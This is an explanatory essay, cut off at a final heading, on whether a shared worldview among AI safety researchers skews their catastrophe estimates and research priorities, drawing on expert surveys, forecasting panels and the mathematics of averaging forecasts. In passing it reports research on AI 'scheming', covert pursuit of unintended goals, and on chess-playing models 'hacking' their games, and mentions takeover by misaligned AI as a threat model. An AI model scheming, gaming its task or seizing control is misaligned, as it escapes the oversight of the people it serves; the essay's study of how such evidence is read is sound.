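# Does a shared worldview in AI safety communities bias risk estimates and research agendas?

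## What is the worry, and what would count as bias?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the widest definition, which includes any project aimed at reducing harm from AI, such as work on biased algorithms or privacy. They also document that the field's own researchers and organisations often use the term more narrowly, as though safety were mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause.

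The AI safety community, in the sense that concerns its critics, mostly follows the narrower usage. It is a set of overlapping groups that work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI: safety teams at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR (which tests what new models can do), university researchers and policy staff. Many of them came to the subject through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money and effort do the most good. Others came through the rationalists, a largely online community devoted to better reasoning, whose forum LessWrong also carries a good deal of AI safety research. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats all of these as one "epistemic community", with common values and common ways of producing knowledge, and traces how web forums, careers advice, forecasting,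 research papers and prize competitions keep it going. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds money and friendship to the list. Donors with ties to effective altruism pay for much of the work done outside companies, and researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where some of them live with, date and work beside one another. (Transformer is an online publication about AI, and one of those donors is its main funder.)

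Outsiders rely on this community for estimates of danger. A risk estimate is a stated probability that a defined bad outcome will happen by a given date. The most quoted is "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as final. An estimate usually rests on a threat model, an account of how AI would cause the harm. In one common threat model, a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from what people intended, takes control. In another, a few people use AI to seize power. Many of these accounts begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do most human work.

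The community also decides what to study. A research agenda is the set of questions a group pursues and the methods it uses, and research taste is judgment, before any results are in, about which ideas are worth pursuing. Critics say that people in AI safety think alike, and that this raises their estimates of the risk of catastrophe and narrows their research agendas.

### The superintelligence worldview

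The critics think people in AI safety communities share a worldview as well as similar risk estimates. A worldview is a set of background assumptions that determines which evidence and questions seem relevant. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, have supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe a worldview as a set of assumptions, terms, ways of reading evidence, tools of inquiry, predictions and perhaps values that reinforce one another. They contrast their own worldview with "the superintelligence worldview", which treats the arrival of AI far beyond human ability as the event that matters most.

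Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of how the bundle works. The team behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, often asks them what they think 2027 will look like, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045 and treats the lack of a concrete scenario as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor think that writing such scenarios makes sense only to someone who already holds the other view. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) draws on the history of technology and similarly argues that the split over whether AI will transform society depends more on beliefs about how history moves and how technologies change than on technical facts about AI.

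Worldview homogeneity is the degree to which members of a group share assumptions, such as that AGI is close and will be decisive. People who share these assumptions can still reach different conclusions. For example, one might put p(doom) at 5% and another at 80%.

In October 2025 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, posted an essay that applied the label to the movement's own AI safety people. According to the essay, they think AGI is likely within years, and an AI takeover is so vivid to them that they discuss how it would happen but not whether it would. They treat tests of what models can do as strong evidence of danger. They also tend to start discussing someone's research by asking about that person's threat model, a question that people outside the worldview might reject altogether.

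According to the essay, all this persists because of a feedback loop. AI safety attracts people who find the argument urgent. As they become senior, research agendas form around their assumptions, and grants go to work that fits those assumptions. Newcomers then absorb the same assumptions, and some of them become senior in turn. This loop could operate even if everyone involved were honest and careful.

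The essay is weak evidence, though, and its writer acknowledges this in a note at the top, describing it as based on "vibes" from several years of dealing with people in the field. It appeared during Draft Amnesty Week, which *Announcing Draft Amnesty Week (October 13-19)* describes as a chance to publish unfinished, uncertain or below-standard posts. One commenter objected that the description might fit the effective altruist branch but did not fit the wider field, such as the people at the February conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The commenter had heard mostly cautious statements there that certain dangers were likely enough to deserve work, from people who also worried about inequality, war, pandemics and climate. The writer agreed and limited the charge to effective altruists who work on AI safety.

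Some evidence supports the commenter. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with experts in the field, found that many held the traditional view that takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat, but it also found more opposition to that view than the interviewer had expected. Surveys of the field's make-up are a better guide than either side's impressions.

In another exchange under the essay, a reader pointed out that some people expect superintelligence to kill everyone, while others expect only severe disruption that governments will need to manage. The writer conceded that there were many "sub-worldviews", but said they were united by the belief that AGI will be unprecedented. Defining the worldview this broadly makes it easier to argue that the community shares one, but also makes that charge less damaging, because the belief is compatible with a very wide range of values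 for p(doom). It probably rules out the very lowest values, but it cannot explain why somebody says 50% rather than 5%.

An older post on the same forum, *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, made the complaint in a more testable form by objecting to an expected reading list. It argued that if newcomers must understand all of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and some of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, before anyone will argue with them, people in the field will tend to make the same mistakes. Commenters disputed this too. One had started on AI safety before reading Bostrom and while disliking the approach of Yudkowsky's institute. Another observed that many leading researchers knew both men's views and accepted only parts of them. The post also addressed the objection that mature sciences work the same way, since biologists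 do not take Lamarck seriously and people who rederive physics from scratch are usually cranks. Its answer was that AI safety is much younger and has far fewer testable facts, so a persuasive blog post can shape how people picture the future without any experiment to check its claims.

### Bias, noise and caution

In statistics, bias has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech, where it is an accusation about character. Suppose each person's estimate is the truth plus two errors: a bias, which shifts the whole group's estimates in the same direction, and noise, which is personal. Averaging many estimates tends to cancel the noise, provided the personal errors are independent, but it leaves the bias unchanged however large the group is. People who use the same sources, assumptions or methods can make the same mistakes, which are called correlated errors. A common reading list might produce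 such errors, and adding more people who have read the same list would not remove them.

The size of a lean depends on the scale used to measure it. Percentages make small probabilities look closer together than they are, so forecasters often convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A risk of 5% becomes ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, and an even chance becomes 0. On this scale, the drop from 5% to 0.5% is as large as the rise from 5% to about 36%, and either move would take equally strong evidence to justify. Two people who estimate a risk at 0.5% and 5% therefore disagree a great deal, even though their estimates differ by less than five percentage points.

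Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that because some AI failures could be irreversible, the burden of proof should fall on whoever asserts that a system is safe, and researchers should scrutinise each such assertion as though it were false. This rule concerns how much evidence to demand, so a researcher can follow it strictly and still think the chance of catastrophe is 2%. Such caution becomes bias only if the habit of assuming the worst raises the researcher's estimate of that chance.

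### Three claims inside one

The charge that a shared worldview biases the AI safety community runs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Members of the community share assumptions that bear on their estimates or their choice of research.
2. They share them because of selection or social pressure, and not because the evidence led them there.
3. The result is error in a known direction.

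Critics often argue that people in AI safety share a worldview, then assume that it biases their estimates. But geologists share the assumption that continents move, and nobody trusts their estimates less for it, because they adopted it on the evidence. A belief can also have an unflattering origin and still be correct. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when something related to people's beliefs affects who is there to observe, and it could well operate in a field that people join out of worry. Still, those who joined early may have been the first to understand a good argument. The level of concern in the field also depends on who counts as a member. If only people concerned about future catastrophe count, then a high level of concern among members follows partly from the definition.

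If the first two claims hold but the third remains unproved, it makes sense to trust the community's risk estimates less and to allow that the true risk may be further from them in either direction. Lowering the estimates would require evidence that they are too high. For research agendas, the equivalent would be evidence that the neglected work was worth more than the work the field chose.

The similarity of a group's members does not show whether their estimates are biased. Suppose a bridge closes for high wind on 20 days a year. Five engineers from one office, who trained on the same textbook and use the same wind records, estimate 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 closures, and their average is right. Five local people with very different lives estimate 2, 5, 8, 10 and 15, for an average of 8. All five are too low because the bridge mostly closes at night, when they are all asleep, and their different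 backgrounds do not correct for that. The engineers could also have been wrong together, since they would have agreed just as closely if their wind gauge had been faulty.

Philosophers of science have studied when agreement deserves trust. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, points out that researchers may reach a consensus for many reasons, including a common bias. He proposes asking whether knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement, and argues that it is when three conditions hold: social calibration (roughly, the parties use the same standards and mean the same things by their terms), an apparent convergence of different kinds of evidence, and social diversity among those who agree. These conditions have mixed implications for AI safety. Common standards count in favour of a consensus, so some of what critics call groupthink is a precondition for meaningful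 agreement. The community looks weakest on diversity, if the critics describe it correctly. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about how far the community's evidence converges.

All three claims seem to have been true of at least one research field, the study of language in apes. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams raised apes with sign language or tokens and came to believe that the animals were learning to use language. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes how the researchers were attached to their animals, stood to become famous, and collected striking anecdotes without asking how often such things would happen by chance. Then Herb Terrace, who had begun as an enthusiast, recorded every session with his chimpanzee Nim and reviewed the recordings. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs, and that Nim's celebrated 16-sign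 "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange. The errors had all favoured the conclusion that apes could use language, and people learned this because Terrace collected data that could have contradicted his own view.

Summerfield and his co-authors, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, saw similar conditions in the research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a system's makers did not intend. A small, overlapping set of authors from a tight-knit community had written most of the papers, and people who already fear such behaviour may over-read signs of it. Their critique partly supports the third claim. They identified particular over-readings, such as a study of chess-playing models whose definition of a "hack" could include a move that was only unexpected. But these examples concern the interpretation of single experiments and don't show how far anyone's p(doom)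 is off. Summerfield and colleagues concluded that the evidence at the time allowed no strong claim either way about whether models scheme, and they asked for better methods because they took the danger seriously.

The forum post on intellectual diversity contains a more direct attempt. It cites an argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that the classic case for sudden catastrophe conflated two jumps, one from present AI to AGI and one from AGI to superintelligence. According to the post, that case argued for the second jump while taking the first for granted, which made a catastrophic jump look more likely than it was. Whether or not Garfinkel was right, the post gives the kind of argument the third claim needs, because it identifies a shared assumption, explains what is wrong with it, and states which way the estimate moves without it.

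### The same test for low estimates

Colleagues, employers and favourite books can also influence people who put the risk near zero. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from engineering disasters, describes an "optimism bias" as pervasive in Silicon Valley. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. If that is accurate, it is the kind of social pressure that the second claim requires, but it would push risk estimates down. However, this is one anonymous person's account of one company, and it concerns what the company let people publish, which may differ from what they believed.

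Each side already has theories about the other's motives. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks both sides' arguments into chains of reasoning, records pessimists who blame complacency and denial for delays in safety work. It also records opponents who attribute talk of extinction to science fiction, to status anxiety among men threatened by clever machines, or to something like religious error. These theories explain why people hold their beliefs, so at best they support the second claim. They don't show that the beliefs are wrong, since a man anxious about his status or an executive with shares to protect can still be right about AI.

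People can't rule out bias in a view just because it feels obvious to them. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that contradictory worldviews, including their own, can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, links lower concern to unfamiliarity with basic safety concepts. This could mean that the unconcerned have not encountered the arguments. It could equally mean that people who find the arguments unconvincing at first hearing see no reason to learn the vocabulary.

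## How alike are people in AI safety, and how do their estimates compare with others'?

The Centre for Effective Altruism holds a small meeting, the Summit on Existential Security, for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed people who were about to attend, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Those answers are probably the best recent measure of how much the AI safety community's leaders agree.

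The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but a second cluster was at 50% or above, including nine answers of 70% or more.

The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that might cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently, so two people who both answered 25% might have had very different futures in mind. One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if nobody like today's humans were left. Another put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment was a serious possibility but not necessarily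 bad.

The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted it. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and all fell between 2027 and 2045. Several people said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had excluded physical work.

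The organisers also asked where the community should direct more or less effort, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. "Better futures" work, on how good the long-run future will be if humanity survives, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, but respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on it, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards less. When respondents could pick up to three sub-fields for significant extra investment, they favoured advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between the US and China. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14.

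These preferences don't fit the picture of a community fixated on rogue AI, though someone who wants less *additional* work on misalignment may still think it is the largest danger and that enough people already work on it. It's also unclear how respondents understood the question. Some may have imagined dividing a fixed budget, which would force them to mark something down, while others may have wanted every area to grow.

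### Who was at the Summit

When the organisers published the results, one critic called them an echo chamber. The critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they already held a certain cluster of ideas, and had given them memos by some of the cluster's most central figures. Several of the memos promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover. The organisers then polled these people and, the critic said, presented their answers as the views of the field's "leaders and key thinkers". The critic guessed that the cluster accounted for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

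The organiser who replied agreed that the event selected for concern about existential risk, that some popular memos stressed human takeover, and that some people answered after reading them. But the organisers had picked out memos only at the start, and after that attendees' votes decided which ones were prominent. Some of the organisers' picks did worse in the voting than others. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered before reading much, but didn't have full data on the timing. If the critic is right about the memos, they could explain some of the enthusiasm for work on human takeover. They are less likely to explain the 25% median, since most people who lead work on existential risk had presumably formed a view of its size long before the event.

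A second critic named five groups that the invitations might have missed or under-represented: people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Yudkowsky's organisation), campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact, and people around Anthropic, who tend to be more favourable to racing ahead. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The critic cared more about whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest opponents of the consensus than about how many people came from each group, and guessed that the Summit had done only moderately well on this. A fuller sample could have moved the median either way, since the pause campaigners would probably have raised it and the academics lowered it.

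Self-selection can produce high risk estimates even among people who don't work in AI safety. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event began, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. These estimates were higher than those of the Summit's attendees, who lead work on the problem. The comparison is inexact because the Harvard question concerned AI alone and included a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development. Still, it suggests that people who have only chosen to attend a talk can be more worried than the Summit's attendees, even without a shared career or reading list.

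### What AI researchers say

A more useful comparison is with people who build or study AI but did not choose the subject because of its dangers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed them four times in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

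*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 20,000 were invited, and 15% took part. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", along with a separate question about extremely bad outcomes. The median answer was 5% for three of these four wordings and 10% for the other. On the plainest version, which 1,321 people answered, the mean was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave much higher numbers. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

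The team published its 2024 results in September 2026, so the answers are already two years old. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of the 1,580 respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance, so the median was at least 10%. In the same survey, 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Researchers' estimates seem to have moved towards those of the safety community, though perhaps not far, since the share at 10% or above had already reached 51% on one question in 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published in November, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but someone could hold that policy view at almost any level of estimated risk.

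With a response rate of 15%, the survey may have drawn mainly researchers who were already concerned about AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most recipients could not have known that extinction would come up. The team also paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. AI Impacts concedes that people who work on AI safety were probably keener to reply. But only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which gives a rough upper limit on the share of such people in the sample. Among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate was still 5%.

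The strongest part of this defence is the result for people who had barely thought about the subject, because a surge of activists can't easily explain the 5% median. But if these people give the same median answer as everyone else, 5% may just be what a researcher writes down for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". AI Impacts notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar but somewhat higher numbers. That counts against the idea that reflection makes the worry disappear, though people who were already worried may have been more likely to think about the subject.

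Other critics object to the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that its framing inflates the danger. An experiment cited by AI Impacts gives some support to this kind of concern. Researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These people gave probabilities of extinction that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that anyone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is a reasonable answer to the idea that respondents mistyped a tiny number, but it is weaker evidence that they had a definite number in mind before anyone asked.

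Expert surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. These researchers might expect AGI too early. The effect on risk estimates is harder to predict, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful could be more hopeful about it or more afraid.

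### A panel that forecasts a different catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Superforecasters are people who have been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run questions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked participants how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, which it defined as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years.

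The institute asked for separate estimates under different speeds of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the median expert's estimates for the same dates were 1%, 5% and 10%.

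| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | Summit survey |
| 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | At least 10% | Alexander |
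| Panel experts, May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Panel experts, May–June 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Panel experts, May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years from any cause, by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 15% | Forecasting Research Institute |

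The figures in the median column are not directly comparable, because respondents were asked different questions. If AI systems took permanent control of the world in 2060 but kept everybody alive and comfortable, many Summit attendees would count this as disempowerment, but it would not be a catastrophe on the panel's definition, because hardly anyone would have died. If someone used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, and civilisation recovered within a few decades, that would meet the panel's definition but not the Summit's. Only some outcomes, such as rapid extinction, fall under both. A person could consistently put either probability above the other, so the panel's 10% neither confirms nor contradicts the Summit's 25%.

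The panel's figures also depend on which scenario is assumed. To turn them into an ordinary forecast, we would need to know how likely each expert thought slow and rapid progress were. The medians for the separate scenarios can't simply be averaged.

The last row of the table is the closest match to the Summit's question, since it also covers every cause and runs to 2100. The median expert's answer was 15%, assuming faster progress than most Summit attendees expected (only 22% of them gave AGI an even chance by 2030). The remaining gap could come from the questions' different outcomes, different views of how dangerous such AI would be, or both. The panel's experts gave an estimate for 2100 that was five times as high if AI advances rapidly. People who expect rapid progress would therefore tend to give higher risk estimates even if they agreed with everyone else about how dangerous a given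 system is.

Outsiders sometimes expect more harm or faster progress than experts do. In the panel's ninth wave, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the previous wave, shows the same ordering for AI capabilities. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037.

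### Where the community agrees and where it splits

Everyone at the Summit who shared an answer put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or higher. The median answer among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%, so at least half of them were at or below the lowest answer from the Summit. The community's leaders agree that the risk is not small, unlike a large share of the people who publish AI research.

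Above that floor they disagree a lot. The middle half of the Summit's answers runs from odds of about 1 to 6 (14%) to even odds (50%), a sixfold difference, so people who talk about "the AI safety estimate" are picking one point from a very wide range. The Summit's median was 1 to 3 (25%) and the AI researchers' median in 2023 was 1 to 19 (5%), which is also about a sixfold gap. Two Summit attendees at the edges of the middle half were therefore about as far apart as the typical attendee and the typical AI researcher. If the researchers' median had reached 10% by 2024, the gap between the two groups had shrunk to threefold at most. The comparison between the groups is rough because the Summit's question covered every cause.

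Individual statements from 2026 span much of the same range. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Irving (2026) gives a figure of about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Alexander reports a figure of about 80% for Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now works on the team behind *AI 2027*.

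The Summit's attendees were much closer together on timing, with half of their dates for AGI falling within five years of one another. A commenter compared this with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, because the survey asked about automating every occupation, a higher bar than the Summit's 90% of jobs. Wording matters a great deal in such questions. When the same survey asked when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, the aggregate forecast gave an even chance by 2047. But the commenter thought the choice of respondents explained most of the difference, and a gap between five years and more than 75 is probably too wide for the definitions alone to explain.

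People can agree on a median date for superintelligence and still be very uncertain about when it will arrive. In January 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2195. A group of people with forecasts that wide could still all have a median of 2033.

Summit attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give slightly higher estimates of risk. The correlation between AGI dates and risk estimates was −0.25, so differences over timing accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. This may understate how much timing matters, because almost nobody at the Summit expected AGI to be far away, and a correlation tends to look weak when one of the two quantities hardly varies. Attendees who agreed on a date could still disagree about alignment. In their memos for the meeting, some argued that alignment was going fairly well,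 while others thought that current models were already misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable systems. They also disagreed about whether getting AI to do alignment research was a real strategy or only a hope.

The Summit's results include no breakdown by age, sex, academic discipline or politics. The community is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, which suggests that its members are similar but doesn't show how much their backgrounds affect their estimates. AI Impacts has some evidence on this for AI researchers in general. Women made up only about a tenth of the researchers it contacted in 2023, and they replied at about two thirds of the average rate. The women who did reply tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often than average, and they gave higher probabilities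 of extinction or disempowerment. Backgrounds therefore seem to make some difference, but the median probability was at least 5% for people who had studied in the US, Europe or Asia, and for people in both industry and universities.

The Summit's dates are probably outdated. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other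 people who shortened their timelines after METR's report, but also many sceptics.

Tadepalli (2026), one of the sceptics, says in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the AI safety community as a whole assumes that once AI surpasses humans at AI research, matching the best experts in nearly every other field is just one more research milestone. People with longer timelines often reject this because they expect progress in other fields to be limited by data that is slow to collect outside an AI lab. METR measured only how fast AI research was going, so its report could not settle that disagreement. For a reader who accepts the assumption, the report is strong evidence that superintelligence is close, but Tadepalli argues that it should not change the mind of anyone who expected progress to stall at the step from AI research to other fields.

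## When do varied views improve a group forecast, and when do they add noise?

If people in AI safety share a doubtful assumption, as Tadepalli thinks they do about progress beyond AI research, averaging their forecasts with those of people who don't share it might help. Research on the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of an average to be more accurate than most of the individual answers that go into it, gives this idea some support. The effect is usually modest. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues tested it on 1,000 questions in 50 subjects, and the crowd's answer was typically better than about 65% of the individual ones.

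### What averaging guarantees

Suppose several people estimate a quantity whose true value is T. Person i answers xᵢ, and the average of all the answers is m. Each person's error, xᵢ − T, is the sum of two distances: from that person's answer to the average, and from the average to the truth. Squaring the sum gives

(xᵢ − T)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

When we average this over everybody, the middle term disappears, because the distances from the average add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

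(m − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The squared error of a group's average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Krogh and Vedelsby published this identity in a 1995 paper on combining neural networks, and the social scientist Scott Page popularized it in a 2007 book as the "diversity prediction theorem". Since variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the members' average squared error.

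The bridge closes on 20 days a year. The five local people guessed 2, 5, 8, 10 and 15 days. Their guesses had an average squared error of 163.6 and a spread of 19.6. The squared error of their average was the difference, 144, so their average was 12 days out. The five engineers' guesses ran from 19 to 21, and their average squared error and spread were both 0.4, so their average was exactly right. The local people's guesses had almost fifty times the spread of the engineers' and were far less accurate.

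Adding someone who disagrees does not always improve a group forecast, because it changes both terms in the identity, the spread and the average squared error. If a sixth person joins the engineers and guesses 50 days, the spread rises from 0.4 to about 125, the average squared error rises from 0.4 to about 150, and the group's average moves from 20 to 25. A dissenter helps only when the spread rises by more than the average squared error does, and nobody can check that without knowing the true answer.

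Suppose an AI safety group's average forecast errs by a and an outside group's errs by b, with positive numbers meaning too high. If both groups get equal weight, the combined forecast errs by (a + b)/2. When a is positive, the combined forecast is more accurate than the safety group's only if b is between −3a and a. For example, if the safety group is 20 points too high, adding the outsiders helps if their error is between −60 and +20 points.

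The range is lopsided because errors in opposite directions cancel. Outsiders who are 50 points too low are much less accurate than the safety group, but including them improves the combined forecast, which is then only 15 points too low. Including outsiders who are 30 points too high makes the combined forecast worse, at 25 points too high.

For small probabilities, the lower limit on the other group's estimate hardly matters. Suppose the safety group says 25%, but the available evidence best supports 5%. No estimate can be more than 5 points too low, so averaging with any group's lower estimate will improve the forecast, even if that group's reasons are terrible. But if the evidence best supports 25%, averaging with a lower estimate will make the forecast worse.

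### Why a crowd of similar people stops improving

Varied views can also reduce noise, and here the case for them doesn't depend on which way anyone leans. Suppose that each of n people makes a random error with variance σ² (its average squared size) and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is n lots of σ² plus n(n − 1) lots of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

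σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/n, so it keeps shrinking as people join. If ρ is 1, the variance stays at σ² no matter how many people join.

The Summit on Existential Security published 59 answers. Nobody has measured the correlation ρ between the errors in those answers, but if it were 0.3, for illustration, the variance of their average would be 18.4σ²/59, or about 0.31σ², where σ² is the error variance of a single answer. The average of about 3.2 answers with independent errors would have the same variance. Inviting more attendees of the same kind would hardly help, because the variance can't fall below ρσ², which is equivalent to about 3.3 independent answers. If the correlation were 0.1, the 59 answers would be equivalent to about 8.7 independent ones.

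Suppose ten outsiders join the group, each as accurate as the attendees. Their errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another but none with the attendees' errors. If the two groups' averages get equal weight, the combined forecast is about as accurate as the average of 5.9 independent people. No number of extra attendees could improve the forecast as much, because the outsiders make different mistakes.

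None of this removes a shared bias. A shared bias of 10 points adds 100 to the expected squared error of the average. Becker (2018) points out in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that even an infinite crowd would keep the bias.

### Which average?

Suppose eight out of ten forecasters put a risk at 1% and the other two put it at 50%. The median is 1% and the mean is 10.8%. Averaging the ten log-odds, which are −4.60 for 1% and 0 for 50%, gives −3.68, or about 2.5%. The same ten answers produce group forecasts that differ more than tenfold, depending on the method used to combine them.

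These methods respond to different features of the disagreement. The median would still be 1% if the two worried forecasters had said 2%. The mean depends almost entirely on those two, and would still be about 10% if the other eight had said 0.01%. That same change would lower the average of the log-odds from 2.5% to about 0.06%, so this average depends heavily on how close to zero the unworried forecasters' estimates are.

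The best method depends on why people disagree. If the forecasters hold two rival theories of AI, and each theory deserves credence in proportion to its supporters, the mean is right, because an 80% chance of a 1% risk plus a 20% chance of a 50% risk is 10.8%. If the two high answers come from people who misunderstood the question, the median is safer. Averaging log-odds probably makes most sense when forecasters weigh similar evidence but disagree about its strength. The choice has large effects in practice. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean risk on the plainest question was about three times the median.

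On factual questions, the wrong kind of average can give a very inaccurate group estimate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked students in Zurich for the population density of Switzerland, which was 184 people per square kilometre. The mean answer was 2,644, because a few people were wrong by orders of magnitude. The median was 130, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers, was 132. Across all six questions, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's answer in only 21% of cases, while the average of the logarithms was closer in 77%. The geometric mean reduced the effect of outliers but didn't correct the students' shared tendency to guess low, and it was too low on every question, by between 12% and 55%.

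### How much of a forecaster's error is bias?

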